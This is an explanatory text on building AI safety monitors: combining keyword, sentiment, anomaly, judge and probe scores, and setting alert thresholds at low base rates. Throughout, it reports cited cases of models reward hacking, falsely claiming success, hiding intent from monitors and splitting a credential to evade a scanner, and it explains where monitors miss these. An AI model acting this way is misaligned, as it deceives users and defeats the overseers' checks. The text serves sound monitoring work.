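# Combining safety signals into one concern level, and setting alert thresholds when problems are rare

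## What is a combined safety monitor, and how are its errors counted?

A combined safety monitor is a program that checks an AI system's work for signs of trouble. It runs several different detectors on each record of that work, merges their scores into one number, and raises an alert when the number is high enough. AI developers want these monitors because language models now write software, operate other programs and work unattended for hours, producing more output than any human staff could read. Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This gives a monitor some evidence of how a model arrived at an action, though the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer.

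Most of the terms for a monitor's errors are also used in medical testing, where doctors ask how many sick people a test misses and how many healthy people it wrongly flags.

### One trace, from detectors to action

Suppose a user asks a coding agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files) to repair a program until its tests pass. After several failures, the agent notes in its reasoning that the last test checks only one value. It rewrites the program to return that value directly, then tells the user that the bug is gone. The reasoning, edits and closing message form the trace, the record that the monitor reads.

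Each detector reads the trace and returns one score or flag. A keyword detector searches for listed words such as "bypass", finds none and returns 0. A sentiment detector, which measures emotional tone, returns 0.1. An anomaly detector, which measures how much a trace differs from usual ones, returns 0.7 because few repairs consist of a single fixed value. An LLM judge, a second language model prompted to score the trace, returns 0.8. Some developers add an activation probe, a small classifier trained on the monitored model's internal states.

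The combiner takes these scores as input and returns one score, the concern level, here 0.72. It can be a simple rule, such as taking the highest score, or a trained model, which engineers often call a meta-classifier. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) tests a small combiner built around its own detector, TRACT, which looks for reasoning that ends in wrong answers. It combines TRACT's score with that of one other detector at a time, using logistic regression, a standard method that learns a weight for each input. For every model, the best pairing scored 5 to 20 points higher than TRACT alone on a 100-point scale of ranking accuracy. TRACT may not be the better detector in that pair, however, so these results don't show whether combining the scores was better than using the better detector alone.

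The monitor raises an alert when the concern level is at or above a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the invented trace triggers an alert. Some monitors output bands instead of a fine-grained number. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes a monitor for coding agents used inside the company that assigns each case a type of misbehaviour and a severity from 0 to 4. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so severity 3 is in practice the threshold for human review.

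After an alert, the mildest response is to log the trace for later study. A monitor can also send the trace to a human reviewer, block the agent's next step, or report the case to somebody outside the session, such as the developer's security team. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a blocking monitor that can pause a long-running session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and lets the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI built it after a scanner spotted an access credential and stopped a model, which then split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran. Each step could seem acceptable on its own, so the new monitor reads the whole trajectory.

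Developers could also use an alert in training, by penalising the reasoning that triggered it. However, *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) recounts OpenAI's finding that such penalties made models state bad intentions less often in their written reasoning, but most of the misbehaviour continued with the intent hidden.

### What counts as problematic

To count a monitor's errors, someone first has to judge which traces in a test set are truly problematic. In practice, "problematic" covers planning to deceive, cheating on a test or task, and helping with serious harm.

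Even for cheating, which looks like the simplest category, the label can depend on the user's instructions. Researchers call cheating reward hacking, which the *Comprehensive Survey* defines as exploiting flaws or ambiguities in the measure of success to score highly without doing the intended task. The coding agent above seems to fit this definition. But if the user had written "I don't care how, just get the test to pass", a fair reader might consider the same edit obedient and object only to the false report to the user.

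Deception is worse, because people define it differently. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it means that the response to the user misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus more narrowly on what they call strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. *The Point of No Return* (2026) bases the label on the model's action. In one of its test environments, the model plays an investment adviser, and the trace is deceptive if the adviser recommends the inferior product that pays it a high commission. This kind of label is easy to apply, but it doesn't explain why the model made the recommendation.

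Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind see the difficulty as working out why a model behaves as it does. They point to a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. The model came to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which fooled the monitor. The summaries don't show whether the model planned to conceal anything or had merely acquired a reflex, and Smith and colleagues consider it unclear whether a detector of strategic deception should flag this behaviour. To find out, one would have to vary the situation and see whether the model's behaviour changes with what the other party believes.

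Role-play also makes it harder to label a response as honest or dishonest. In a published honesty test, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House and has the President ask about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that all was secure, but added stage directions about its posture and pulse. That answer would count as dishonest under the test's rules, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was deceiving anyone. They also told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it so hard to convince it otherwise that they prefer to call this a changed belief rather than a lie.

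Labels for two kinds of problem can even conflict on the same trace. An early version of another test set asked a model a question about viruses and added that the correct answer would help the user build a biological weapon. Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong answer and then explained that it had done so on purpose to obstruct the user. A labeller looking for false statements would mark this trace as problematic, while one looking for help with serious harm would mark it as harmless.

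One shortcut is to label a trace deceptive when the model writes in its chain of thought that it intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues regard this as sound for current models but incomplete. Any deception that doesn't show in the reasoning is labeled "harmless", so when a monitor that reads the same reasoning lets it through, the miss is counted as a correct decision.

Severity adds one more source of disagreement. In its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI lists needless requests for confirmation among deceptive behaviours, which is a long way from sabotage. The company's figures for GPT-5.5 give an idea of how much such choices matter. Its monitor gave a severity of 3 or more to 97.6% of its readings of 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as severity 3. Staff had marked a further 63 transcripts as borderline, and there the share fell to 69%. Pool the two groups and the monitor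 finds about 76%. All three percentages describe one monitor at one threshold, and the only thing that differs is which transcripts count as problematic. (Twenty-one is also a very small number from which to estimate anything.)

### Four outcomes and five measures

Each labeled trace falls into one of four categories. A problematic trace that raises an alert is a true positive, and one that doesn't is a false negative, or miss. A harmless trace that raises an alert is a false positive, or false alarm, and one that doesn't is a true negative.

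As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled traces, 500 problematic and 500 harmless, and sets the threshold at 0.6. 350 of the problematic traces raise an alert and 150 do not, while 25 of the harmless traces raise an alert and 475 do not. Five measures can be calculated from these counts.

| Measure | Question it answers | On this set |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | What share of problematic traces raise an alert? | 350 / 500 = 70% |
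| Specificity | What share of harmless traces raise no alert? | 475 / 500 = 95% |
| False positive rate | What share of harmless traces raise an alert? | 25 / 500 = 5% |
| Precision | What share of alerts are true? | 350 / 375 = 93% |
| Base rate | What share of all traces are problematic? | 500 / 1,000 = 50% |

Specificity and the false positive rate always add up to 100%. People most often confuse the false positive rate with the share of alerts that are false. Here the false positive rate is 25 out of 500 harmless traces, or 5%, and the share of alerts that are false is 25 out of 375, or about 7%. The two are close because half the traces in the set are problematic. Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from only one kind of trace, so mixing the same traces in different proportions doesn't change them. Precision does depend on the mix, and it falls sharply when problems are rare.

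For example, OpenAI estimated that its monitor for deception in GPT-5's reasoning had a precision of 81% and a recall of 84% on an internal set of conversations. So about one flag in five was wrong, and the monitor missed about one deceptive conversation in six. OpenAI adds that the figures mix minor deceptions with more worrying ones. We can't tell from them whether the missed deceptions were mostly minor.

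The counts weight every miss equally. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, object to this for machines such as drones and self-driving cars, because overlooking a pedestrian on the pavement is less dangerous than overlooking one on the road. They score a monitor by the hazard it removes, the hazard that remains, and the useful work lost to its interventions. The first two always sum to the hazard of the system without a monitor. These scores better reflect what an operator cares about, but they require an estimate of the harm behind each error, which is why most studies of AI monitors use counts instead.

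Some misses also have causes that adjusting the monitor cannot fix. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examines models whose training rewarded something other than what the designers intended. The monitor, itself a language model, read the chains of thought, and its biggest failures were false negatives. The models either reasoned as if they were complying and then cheated in the output, or shortened their reasoning to a few uninformative phrases. A much stronger monitor raised two summary scores based on sensitivity and specificity by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. The monitor did catch cheating on coding questions when the reasoning stayed long and contained a draft of the solution.

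### Moving the threshold

The same 1,000 traces give different results at other thresholds.

| Threshold | Problematic traces with an alert (of 500) | Harmless traces with an alert (of 500) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 200 | 5 | 40% | 99% | 98% |
| 0.6 | 350 | 25 | 70% | 95% | 93% |
| 0.4 | 450 | 80 | 90% | 84% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 490 | 200 | 98% | 60% | 71% |

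Lowering the threshold keeps every existing alert and can add new ones, so sensitivity never falls and specificity never rises. The tradeoff between them changes with the threshold. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 catches 100 more problematic traces and adds 55 false alarms, while lowering it further to 0.2 catches only 40 more and adds 120 false alarms. The best row depends on how harmful a missed problem is compared with a false alarm, which the table doesn't show.

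In a published test, OpenAI checked how well its severity monitor catches kinds of misbehaviour that its instructions don't describe. It deleted each known category from the instructions in turn and reran the monitor. The monitor still caught 95% of the cases it currently rates 3 when the threshold was severity 2, but less than half when the threshold was 3. OpenAI is now building extra stages to escalate unusual cases rated 1 or 2.

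A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the whole table as one line, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis. Each threshold gives one point, so the table's four thresholds give (1%, 40%), (5%, 70%), (16%, 90%) and (40%, 98%). If the scores carry no information, the curve is a diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, because problematic and harmless traces raise alerts equally often. Better scores bring the curve closer to the top left corner. Changing the threshold only moves the monitor along its curve, so the developer needs better detectors or a better combiner to raise the curve.

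The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) summarizes the curve as a single number, which is 0.5 for the diagonal and 1 for perfect separation. It equals the probability that a random problematic trace scores above a random harmless one, with ties counted as half. The invented set has 500 × 500 = 250,000 such pairs. If scores in the same fifth of the scale count as ties, 232,900 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.93.

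An area of 0.93 sounds excellent, but it can mislead because it includes thresholds that nobody would use. Almost two thirds of it comes from the part of the curve where more than 40% of harmless traces raise an alert. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information*, a paper on medical tests, mentions the usual remedy of restricting the curve to the range of interest. For a monitor with heavy traffic, that range is a narrow strip at the far left, where few harmless traces raise an alert.

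### The running example

The following chapters use one hypothetical monitor as an example. It checks 1,000,000 traces a day, of which 100 are problematic and 999,900 are harmless, so the base rate is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. These numbers are invented, but they are plausible. When OpenAI had GPT-5.5 redo samples of the company's internal coding work, its monitor rated 0.01% of the results as severity 3 and none as severity 4. The true rate could be higher or lower, because that figure counts what the monitor flagged.

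This rarity also explains why test sets tend to be balanced, like the one above. *The Point of No Return*, for instance, uses 2,500 honest and 2,500 deceptive trajectories for each model it studies. A developer who drew 1,000 traces at random from the imagined traffic would find no problematic traces about nine times out of ten. To collect 500 problematic traces that way, people would have to read and label about 5,000,000 traces, or five full days of the system's output.

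## What do keyword, sentiment and anomaly detectors measure, and what do they miss?

Keyword, sentiment and anomaly detectors need the least computation of any part of a monitor. Developers use them because words, tone and rarity are much easier to compute than harm. The detectors work because these three properties sometimes accompany harm, but all three also occur without it.

Suppose a monitor reads three invented traces, of which only the second is problematic. The first is a security lesson. A student asks how phishing works, and the model explains that "the attacker steals the victim's password, then deletes the logs to hide the theft". The second is a calm plan to deceive. An agent has moved a company's records to a new database, and it reasons: "The migration lost 312 records. The client will be happy with a clean summary, so I will report a successful transfer and thank them for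 their patience." The third is an odd calculation. A puzzle designer asks for the date of Easter in every year up to 9999, written in base 7, and the model fills many pages with digits.

### Keyword detectors

The simplest keyword detector has a list of words and returns 1 if any of them occurs in the trace, or counts how many do. Developers often add regular expressions, which are patterns that match many different strings, such as any command that deletes a folder and its contents, whatever the folder's name. These detectors run almost instantly, and anyone can see why they fired. A detector that looks for "steal", "password", "bypass" and "malware", with a pattern for word endings, matches two entries in the security lesson and none in the other traces, so it flags the lesson and misses the plan. Adding "report" and "successful" to the list would catch the plan, but it would also flag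 a large share of honest agent work.

A more flexible method gives each word a weight, called TF-IDF (term frequency, inverse document frequency):

weight(w, d) = tf(w, d) × ln(N / df(w))

Here tf(w, d) is the number of times word w occurs in trace d, N is the number of traces in a reference collection, and df(w) is the number of those traces that contain w. If 100 traces in a collection of 10,000 contain "password", one occurrence of it has a weight of ln(100), or 4.6. One occurrence of "successful", if 2,000 traces contain it, has a weight of 1.6, and one of "the", if all of them contain it, has a weight of 0.

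A high weight only means that a word is common in this trace and rare in others. To turn the weights into a harm score, a developer trains a classifier, such as logistic regression, on labelled traces. The classifier learns a coefficient for every word, and the coefficients may not match people's intuitions about which words are dangerous. Given enough examples like the calm plan, it could learn that "successful", a word few people would put on a keyword list, is slightly suspicious in a report about a database.

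### Sentiment detectors

A valence lexicon gives each emotional word a number, for instance from −1 for very negative to +1 for very positive. The detector looks up the words in a trace and averages their values. In the security lesson, "attacker" (−0.6), "steals" (−0.8), "victim" (−0.6) and "theft" (−0.8) average −0.7. In the calm plan, "lost" (−0.4), "happy" (0.8), "clean" (0.4), "successful" (0.7), "thank" (0.6) and "patience" (0.4) average +0.42. The Easter calculation has no emotional words and scores 0. A monitor that treats negative tone as a warning would therefore rank the calm plan, the only harmful trace, as the safest of the three.

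Simple lexicons also misread phrases such as "not happy". Trained classifiers, which learn from texts people have labelled as positive or negative, handle these phrases better. But even a better classifier would still miss the calm plan, because its tone really is cheerful.

Few studies test directly whether tone reveals harmful intent, and the closest one studied people rather than AI. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) had participants write arguments for a given statement and report their own beliefs. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer didn't believe the statement, whether or not the statement was true. The researchers built three collections this way, two in German and one in English, and tested verbal cues that earlier work associates with lying, such as more negative and fewer positive emotion words. The correlations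 with deception were negligible in all three collections. In other English datasets, some cues correlated weakly with deception, but which ones did varied by dataset. A volunteer arguing for something they doubt is very different from an agent planning sabotage, so sentiment might still work on AI traces, but the result weakens the case for borrowing the idea from human lie detection.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) provides more direct evidence that an AI model can misbehave while sounding calm. Researchers found patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts, and artificially strengthened or weakened them while the model worked on coding tasks it couldn't solve honestly. Weakening the "calm" pattern led to more cheating, along with outbursts in capital letters that a sentiment detector could hardly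 miss. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern increased cheating just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical. Anthropic doesn't report running a sentiment detector on these traces. Because the researchers caused the extra cheating by altering the model's internal activity, the experiment doesn't show how often calm cheating happens in ordinary use.

Anthropic suggests monitoring the emotion patterns as an early warning. This would help with text that sounds calm, but it could cause the same problem as the security lesson. In the full paper, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) find that the patterns track whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, rather than persistently tracking the state of any one character, including the assistant. The "desperate" pattern also activates when the model merely reads someone else's desperate email.

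### Anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector needs no examples of harm. It needs a large set of ordinary traces and a way to turn each trace into numbers, such as its length, its count of commands, or an embedding (a long list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text). One common score is the Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of numbers for the new trace and μ is the average list for ordinary traces. Σ is the covariance matrix, which gives how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose ordinary traces average 20 commands and 2,000 words, with standard deviations of 5 and 500, and a correlation of 0.8 because longer traces usually contain more commands. A trace with 25 commands and 2,500 words has a distance of 1.05. A trace with 25 commands and 1,500 words has a distance of 3.16. Each of its numbers is one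 standard deviation from the average, but the combination is unusual. An agent that runs many commands but explains little may be hiding something, or it may be running a routine batch job.

An isolation forest instead measures how many random splits it takes to separate a trace from the rest. The algorithm randomly picks one of the numbers describing the traces, divides the traces at a random value of it, and repeats this until each trace is alone. Unusual traces need fewer splits. The algorithm builds many such trees and converts a trace's average number of splits, h, into the score 2^(−h/c), where c is the number of splits an average trace needs. With 256 traces per tree, c is about 10.2, so a trace that needs 4 splits scores 0.76 and one that needs 10.2 scores 0.5.

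Both methods would flag the Easter calculation, since almost no other trace consists of base-7 digits. They would probably not flag the calm plan, because most finished jobs end with a short, friendly report. Whether they flag the security lesson depends on the rest of the traffic, since the lesson would look ordinary in a college's tutoring service but strange in an accounting firm.

| Trace | Truth | Keyword detector | Sentiment detector | Anomaly detector |
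|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security lesson | Harmless | False alarm | False alarm | Depends on usual traffic |
| Calm plan to deceive | Problematic | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Odd calculation | Harmless | Correct | Correct | False alarm |

No way of combining these three scores would detect the calm plan, because none of them rises when an agent decides to lie politely. This example was chosen to be hard for the detectors, but many harmful traces do contain alarming words, and a keyword detector catches those with very little computation.

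Another measure of strangeness comes from the monitored model. Before it writes each token (a word or piece of a word), the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The entropy of these probabilities measures how spread out they are:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy is 0.17 if one of four tokens has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, and 1.39 if all four are equally likely. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, approximate the entropy from the 20 most probable tokens, the most that commercial services disclose. They summarise how it varies over an answer in up to 17 numbers and train a small classifier on these to predict whether the answer is right.

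For two models on three sets of maths and science problems, the highest entropy in an answer separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.81. The method was much better at estimating accuracy across groups of answers. After training on two sets of problems, its estimates for other sets had a correlation of at least 0.90 with true accuracy for eight of nine models. These estimates could be accurate even where the classifier was close to chance on single answers. They can help a company find topics its model handles badly, but an alert concerns a single trace. The labels also recorded whether answers were correct, not whether they were attempts at harm.

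*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) includes token probability among its possible signs of deception, but calls it exploratory and notes that it doesn't directly measure truthfulness. The simpler method of asking the model how likely its own answer was to be correct worked well. Low reported belief identified deceptive answers with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the prompt had requested a falsehood, and up to 0.89 when it hadn't. However, some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely after a hidden trigger reported high belief in those false answers.

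### Two experiments that point different ways

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 108 coding-agent runs in which the agent did something unauthorised, such as sending out credentials or installing a back door, and 108 clean runs on the same tasks. One detector applied 847 regular expressions derived from public security rules. Another, an LLM judge (GPT-4.1-mini), rated each step in context. Both read the runs one step at a time, and a single flagged step flagged the whole run. The regular expressions caught 86.1% of the rogue runs but also flagged 77.8% of the clean ones. The judge caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of the clean ones.

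Flagging 78% of all runs at random would catch 78% of the rogue ones, so the 86.1% is only about eight percentage points better than chance. On average the patterns fired five steps before the agent did anything wrong, so many of the catches were false alarms that happened to occur in a bad run. The single-flag rule makes false alarms more common, because one match is enough to flag a run. Runs in the whole dataset average about 13 steps. If every harmless step had an independent 11% chance of matching some pattern, 78% of clean runs of that length would raise an alert.

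Felicia and colleagues also built a cascade that used the patterns to classify steps that seemed clear-cut and sent only the uncertain ones to the judge. It caught 75.9% of the rogue runs and flagged 44.4% of the clean ones, both worse than the judge alone.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied simulated customer service agents that claim to have finished a task when the database shows that they haven't. The detector was a set of decision trees, trained on labelled traces, that used TF-IDF weights for word pairs. When each method flagged 10% of traces for human review, the detector found 72% of the false successes and the best LLM judge found 13%.

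Those two percentages overstate the gap between the methods because they were measured on different test sets. The published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's set and about 45% of the judge's. When false successes make up 45% of the set, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of the traces can find only about 22% of them. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of false successes, and the detector still scores higher on it, with 0.83 against the judge's 0.64.

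The most likely explanation for the opposite results is that the evidence is in different places. In StepShield the violation is an action in the trace, and a judge given the task can detect that nobody asked the agent to copy the credentials. The clean run on the same task probably contains much of the same security vocabulary, so the patterns match both runs. False and real successes both end with a confident message, and the difference between them is in the database. Advani found that the judges treated confident language as evidence of completion. Giving them the full task specification didn't help, and the best judge scored 0.63 with it.

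Training probably matters too. The 847 patterns came from general security rules, while Advani's detector learned from labelled traces of agents doing the same kinds of work. Much of what it learned was specific to its training domain. When he trained it on airline requests and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to 0.67. A simpler version reached 0.79 to 0.83 with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain. The detector may also have learned which requests tend to go wrong, since its AUROC was 0.94 when the same tasks could appear in both training and testing.

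One might also suspect that the detector rediscovered its own labels, because Advani identified false successes by searching the closing messages for phrases such as "successfully". He checked this by hiding the 30 most important trigger words, which changed the AUROC by only 0.001. He then repeated the study on coding agents, with labels from a database field and a detector that read only the sequence of calls to other programs. It scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54. The typical false success was an agent that read data over and over, changed nothing and declared the job done. (The comparison there was between false claims of success and honest admissions of failure, which is a different problem from telling false successes from real ones.)

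Neither ranking is sure to hold for other traffic. Language models wrote the StepShield runs and another language model helped to check them, so the runs may over-represent violations that a language model easily recognises. The judges in Advani's study all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A change of style can also easily change his detector's verdicts. When he rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, about 20–25% of the verdicts flipped, for both detectors and judges.

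Speed is a reason to keep simple detectors even where judges are more accurate. Advani's detector took about 1.2 milliseconds per trace, while a judge call took about 4 seconds. For the imagined monitor with 1,000,000 traces a day, the detector would need 20 minutes on one processor, and judge calls made one after another would take 46 days. To keep up, the operator would need at least 46 judge calls running at all times.

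### Guard models, LLM judges and activation probes

A guard model, such as Llama Guard 4 or Qwen3Guard, is a language model trained to read a safety policy and classify text as safe or unsafe. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) notes that such models often depend on a fixed list of harms. The guard models tested in the paper had no category for an agent that obeys malicious instructions hidden in something it reads, such as an email. An LLM judge is easier to adapt because the developer can rewrite its prompt.

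Judges can still mistake alarming content for harm, as keyword detectors do. Pramod and colleagues built traces in which an agent refuses a harmful request. Judges built on most of the models they tried flagged 28–48% of these refusals, far above the study's 10% limit on false positives, even though the prompt told them to rate the agent's action. Judges can perform much worse when the prompt asks about the content. On traces with hidden malicious instructions, a judge that rated the intent of the whole conversation had an AUROC of 0.52, because the malicious text is there whether the agent obeys it or not. The same model scored 0.985 when the prompt asked about the agent's current action.

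When a model writes out its reasoning, much of the text a judge reads is this chain of thought. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that a monitor caught far more cheating when it read the reasoning as well as the actions. That advantage is lost if models learn to hide their intent, as they did under the training penalties described earlier.

Even without such penalties, written reasoning may not show what drove an answer. Anthropic's experiment is unusually clear evidence of this because the researchers had pushed the model towards cheating themselves, by strengthening the "desperate" pattern, and in some cases the reasoning showed no sign of that influence. Reasoning can also make a false claim look better supported. In Advani's customer service traces, 79% of the failures by Qwen3-Max-Thinking were false successes, the highest share of any model.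 It tended to produce arguments that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

Activation probes don't rely on what the model writes about itself. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, h, and a typical probe is a logistic regression on that list:

ŷ = σ(Wh + b)

The probe learns the weights W and the constant b from labelled examples, and the function σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) uses this formula to predict, before the model writes any tokens, whether a prompt will lead to a harmful response. Probes need little extra computation, because the model has to compute h anyway. But they require access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have.

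Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from non-deceptive ones. The probes' accuracy was no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70–80% on models with more than 7 billion, and above 90% on versions trained to reason. Depending on the model, they also found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions in the activations that carry information about deception. A developer therefore shouldn't expect a single "lying" signal.

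A probe's accuracy can also depend on how researchers produced the lies. Asad and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cooney and others in which detectors based on activations and token probabilities performed substantially worse when the lying came from training rather than from an instruction in the prompt. A deployed model that deceives its user will usually have no such instruction, so high accuracy on prompted lies is weak evidence that a probe would catch the deception.

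## How are unlike scores turned into one concern level?

Detectors return scores in different units. For one trace, a keyword detector might return a count of 3, a sentiment detector a tone of −0.2 and an anomaly detector a distance of 4.5. Their sum, 7.3, means very little, because tone can change it by at most 1, distance has no upper limit, and a negative tone, the supposed warning sign, lowers it. A developer therefore needs to put the scores on a common scale before choosing how to combine them. Most of the methods below come from biometrics, where engineers recognise a person by combining several imperfect face or voice detectors.

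### Putting the scores on a common scale

The simplest common scale is the z-score:

z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the trace's score, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that score among ordinary traces. Suppose ordinary traces average 0.5 listed words, a tone of 0.1 and a distance of 1.5, with standard deviations of 1, 0.3 and 1. The three scores above become 2.5, −1 and 3. The developer then flips the sign of the tone score so that higher always means more suspicious, which gives 2.5, 1 and 3.

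Z-scores work badly when a score is lopsided, such as a count of listed words that is zero for most traces and in the dozens for a few. A harmless summary of a crime novel could contain 60 listed words and get a z-score of 59.5, which would outweigh the scores from all the other detectors.

Converting scores to ranks avoids this. A trace's rank is the share of ordinary traces that score lower, so even the crime novel can't exceed 1. But ranks squeeze together the extreme scores, which are the ones that matter for alerts. A trace that outscores 99.9% of ordinary traces and one that outscores 99.999% differ in rank by less than 0.001. Yet in a million ordinary traces, about 1,000 score as high as the first and only 10 score as high as the second.

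Z-scores and ranks measure how unusual a score is, while the likelihood ratio measures how strongly it suggests a problem. If 8% of problematic traces and 2% of harmless ones have a distance between 3 and 4, a distance in that range has a likelihood ratio of 4. Developers usually take the logarithm, here 1.39, because logarithms can be added. A score that carries no information then becomes 0, and one that suggests harmlessness becomes negative. The data determine the sign, so if problematic agents turn out to be more cheerful than honest ones, a cheerful tone gets a positive value, whatever the developer expected.

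The price is that somebody has to collect labelled problematic traces, and counting them range by range takes a lot of them. Brümmer and Doddington (2013), in *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules*, use a straight line instead, so that only two numbers have to be learned:

ℓ = A·s + B

A raw score s can be converted to a log likelihood ratio ℓ with a straight line, ℓ = As + B. With A = 0.9 and B = −1.5, a distance of 3.2 gives ℓ = 1.38, or a likelihood ratio of about 4. A single line can't be accurate for both low and high scores. Brümmer and Doddington, working on voice recognition, got better results at low false positive rates when they fitted the line mainly to the high scores.

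Some detectors already return probabilities. *View selection in multi-view stacking* (Van Loon, Fokkema and colleagues, 2020) advises against converting these to z-scores, because their spread is informative. A detector whose outputs always fall between 0.48 and 0.52 has learned almost nothing, but z-scores would make its outputs look as informative as those of a detector that ranges from 0.01 to 0.99.

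### Any detector, every detector, or the highest score

Suppose the monitor has three detectors that each either flag a trace or don't:

| Detector | Flags among problematic traces | Flags among harmless traces | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| Sentiment | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Anomaly | 20% | 5% | 4 |

The OR rule raises an alert if any detector flags the trace. A harmless trace escapes only if all the detectors leave it alone. When their false alarms are independent, the probability of escaping is the product of (1 − f) over the detectors, where f is each one's false positive rate. The false positive rate of the combination is therefore:

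F = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₖ)

For the three detectors, the combined false positive rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95, or 27.8%. With 999,900 harmless traces a day, the monitor would raise about 278,000 false alarms daily. The same formula with sensitivities instead of false positive rates gives 66.4%, so the monitor would catch about 66 of the 100 problematic traces.

False alarms are rarely independent, but the combined rate must still be between 20% and 30%. It is 20%, the highest single rate, when the sentiment detector also flags every harmless trace that the other two flag, and it rises to 30%, the sum of the rates, when no two detectors flag the same harmless trace.

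A developer can also start from a target combined false-alarm rate, α, and work out the rate each detector may have. For k independent detectors, that rate is 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k), known as the Šidák correction. The Bonferroni correction, α/k, keeps the combined rate at or below α even if the detectors are not independent. With a target of 0.1% and three detectors, Šidák allows each detector 0.03334% and Bonferroni allows 0.03333%, so there is little reason to assume independence. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes both corrections for tests that monitor a safety classifier for drift, though its main experiment used one test and so needed neither.

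The AND rule raises an alert only if every detector flags the trace. If the detectors are independent, their rates multiply, so the false positive rate falls to 0.05%, or 500 false alarms a day, and sensitivity falls to 2.4%. Overlap between the detectors' false alarms lowers the total under OR but raises it under AND. In the worst case, the AND rule's false positive rate equals the lowest single rate, 5%, or 50,000 false alarms a day.

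If the detectors return scores on a common scale, the developer can use the highest score as the concern level. This is equivalent to the OR rule, because the highest score reaches the threshold exactly when at least one score does. Using the lowest score is likewise equivalent to the AND rule. The highest score can also be used to rank traces, but it ignores all the other scores, so three fairly suspicious scores count for no more than one.

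In *On Combining Classifiers*, Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998) tested such rules by identifying 37 people from frontal face, profile and voice. They set each threshold so that the system rejected the right person as often as it accepted an impostor. Taking the highest score gave an error rate of 12.2%, as bad as the worst of the three detectors. Taking the lowest gave 4.5%, and adding the scores gave 0.7%. With only 37 genuine matches, one wrong rejection is 2.7% of the total. Small differences between the rules could therefore be luck, but the gap between 12.2% and 0.7% is harder to explain that way.

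### Weighted sums

A weighted sum uses all the scores and lets the developer trust some detectors more than others:

c = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

The first chapter described a coding agent that rewrote a program to return a single fixed value. Its trace scored 0 for keywords, 0.1 for sentiment, 0.7 for anomaly and 0.8 from the LLM judge. Weights of 0.8 for the judge, 0.1 each for anomaly and sentiment, and 0 for keywords give that chapter's concern level of 0.72. Equal weights give 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.6, so the trace would not trigger an alert.

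Hand-set weights are reasonable when a developer has no labelled problematic traces, and a reviewer can easily see how the total was calculated. But the method gives the developer no way to determine whether 0.8 is a better weight for the judge than 0.5. The total also has no meaning outside the monitor, since a total of 0.72 is neither a probability nor a likelihood ratio.

### Adding log likelihood ratios

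Once every score is a likelihood ratio, probability theory supplies the rule. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that a trace is problematic:

odds after the scores = odds before the scores × likelihood ratio

If the detectors are independent among problematic traces and also among harmless ones, their likelihood ratios multiply. A trace that all three detectors flag has a combined ratio of 8 × 1.5 × 4 = 48. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the odds that the trace is problematic start at 1 to 9,999 and become 48 to 9,999, a probability of 48/10,047, or about 0.48%.

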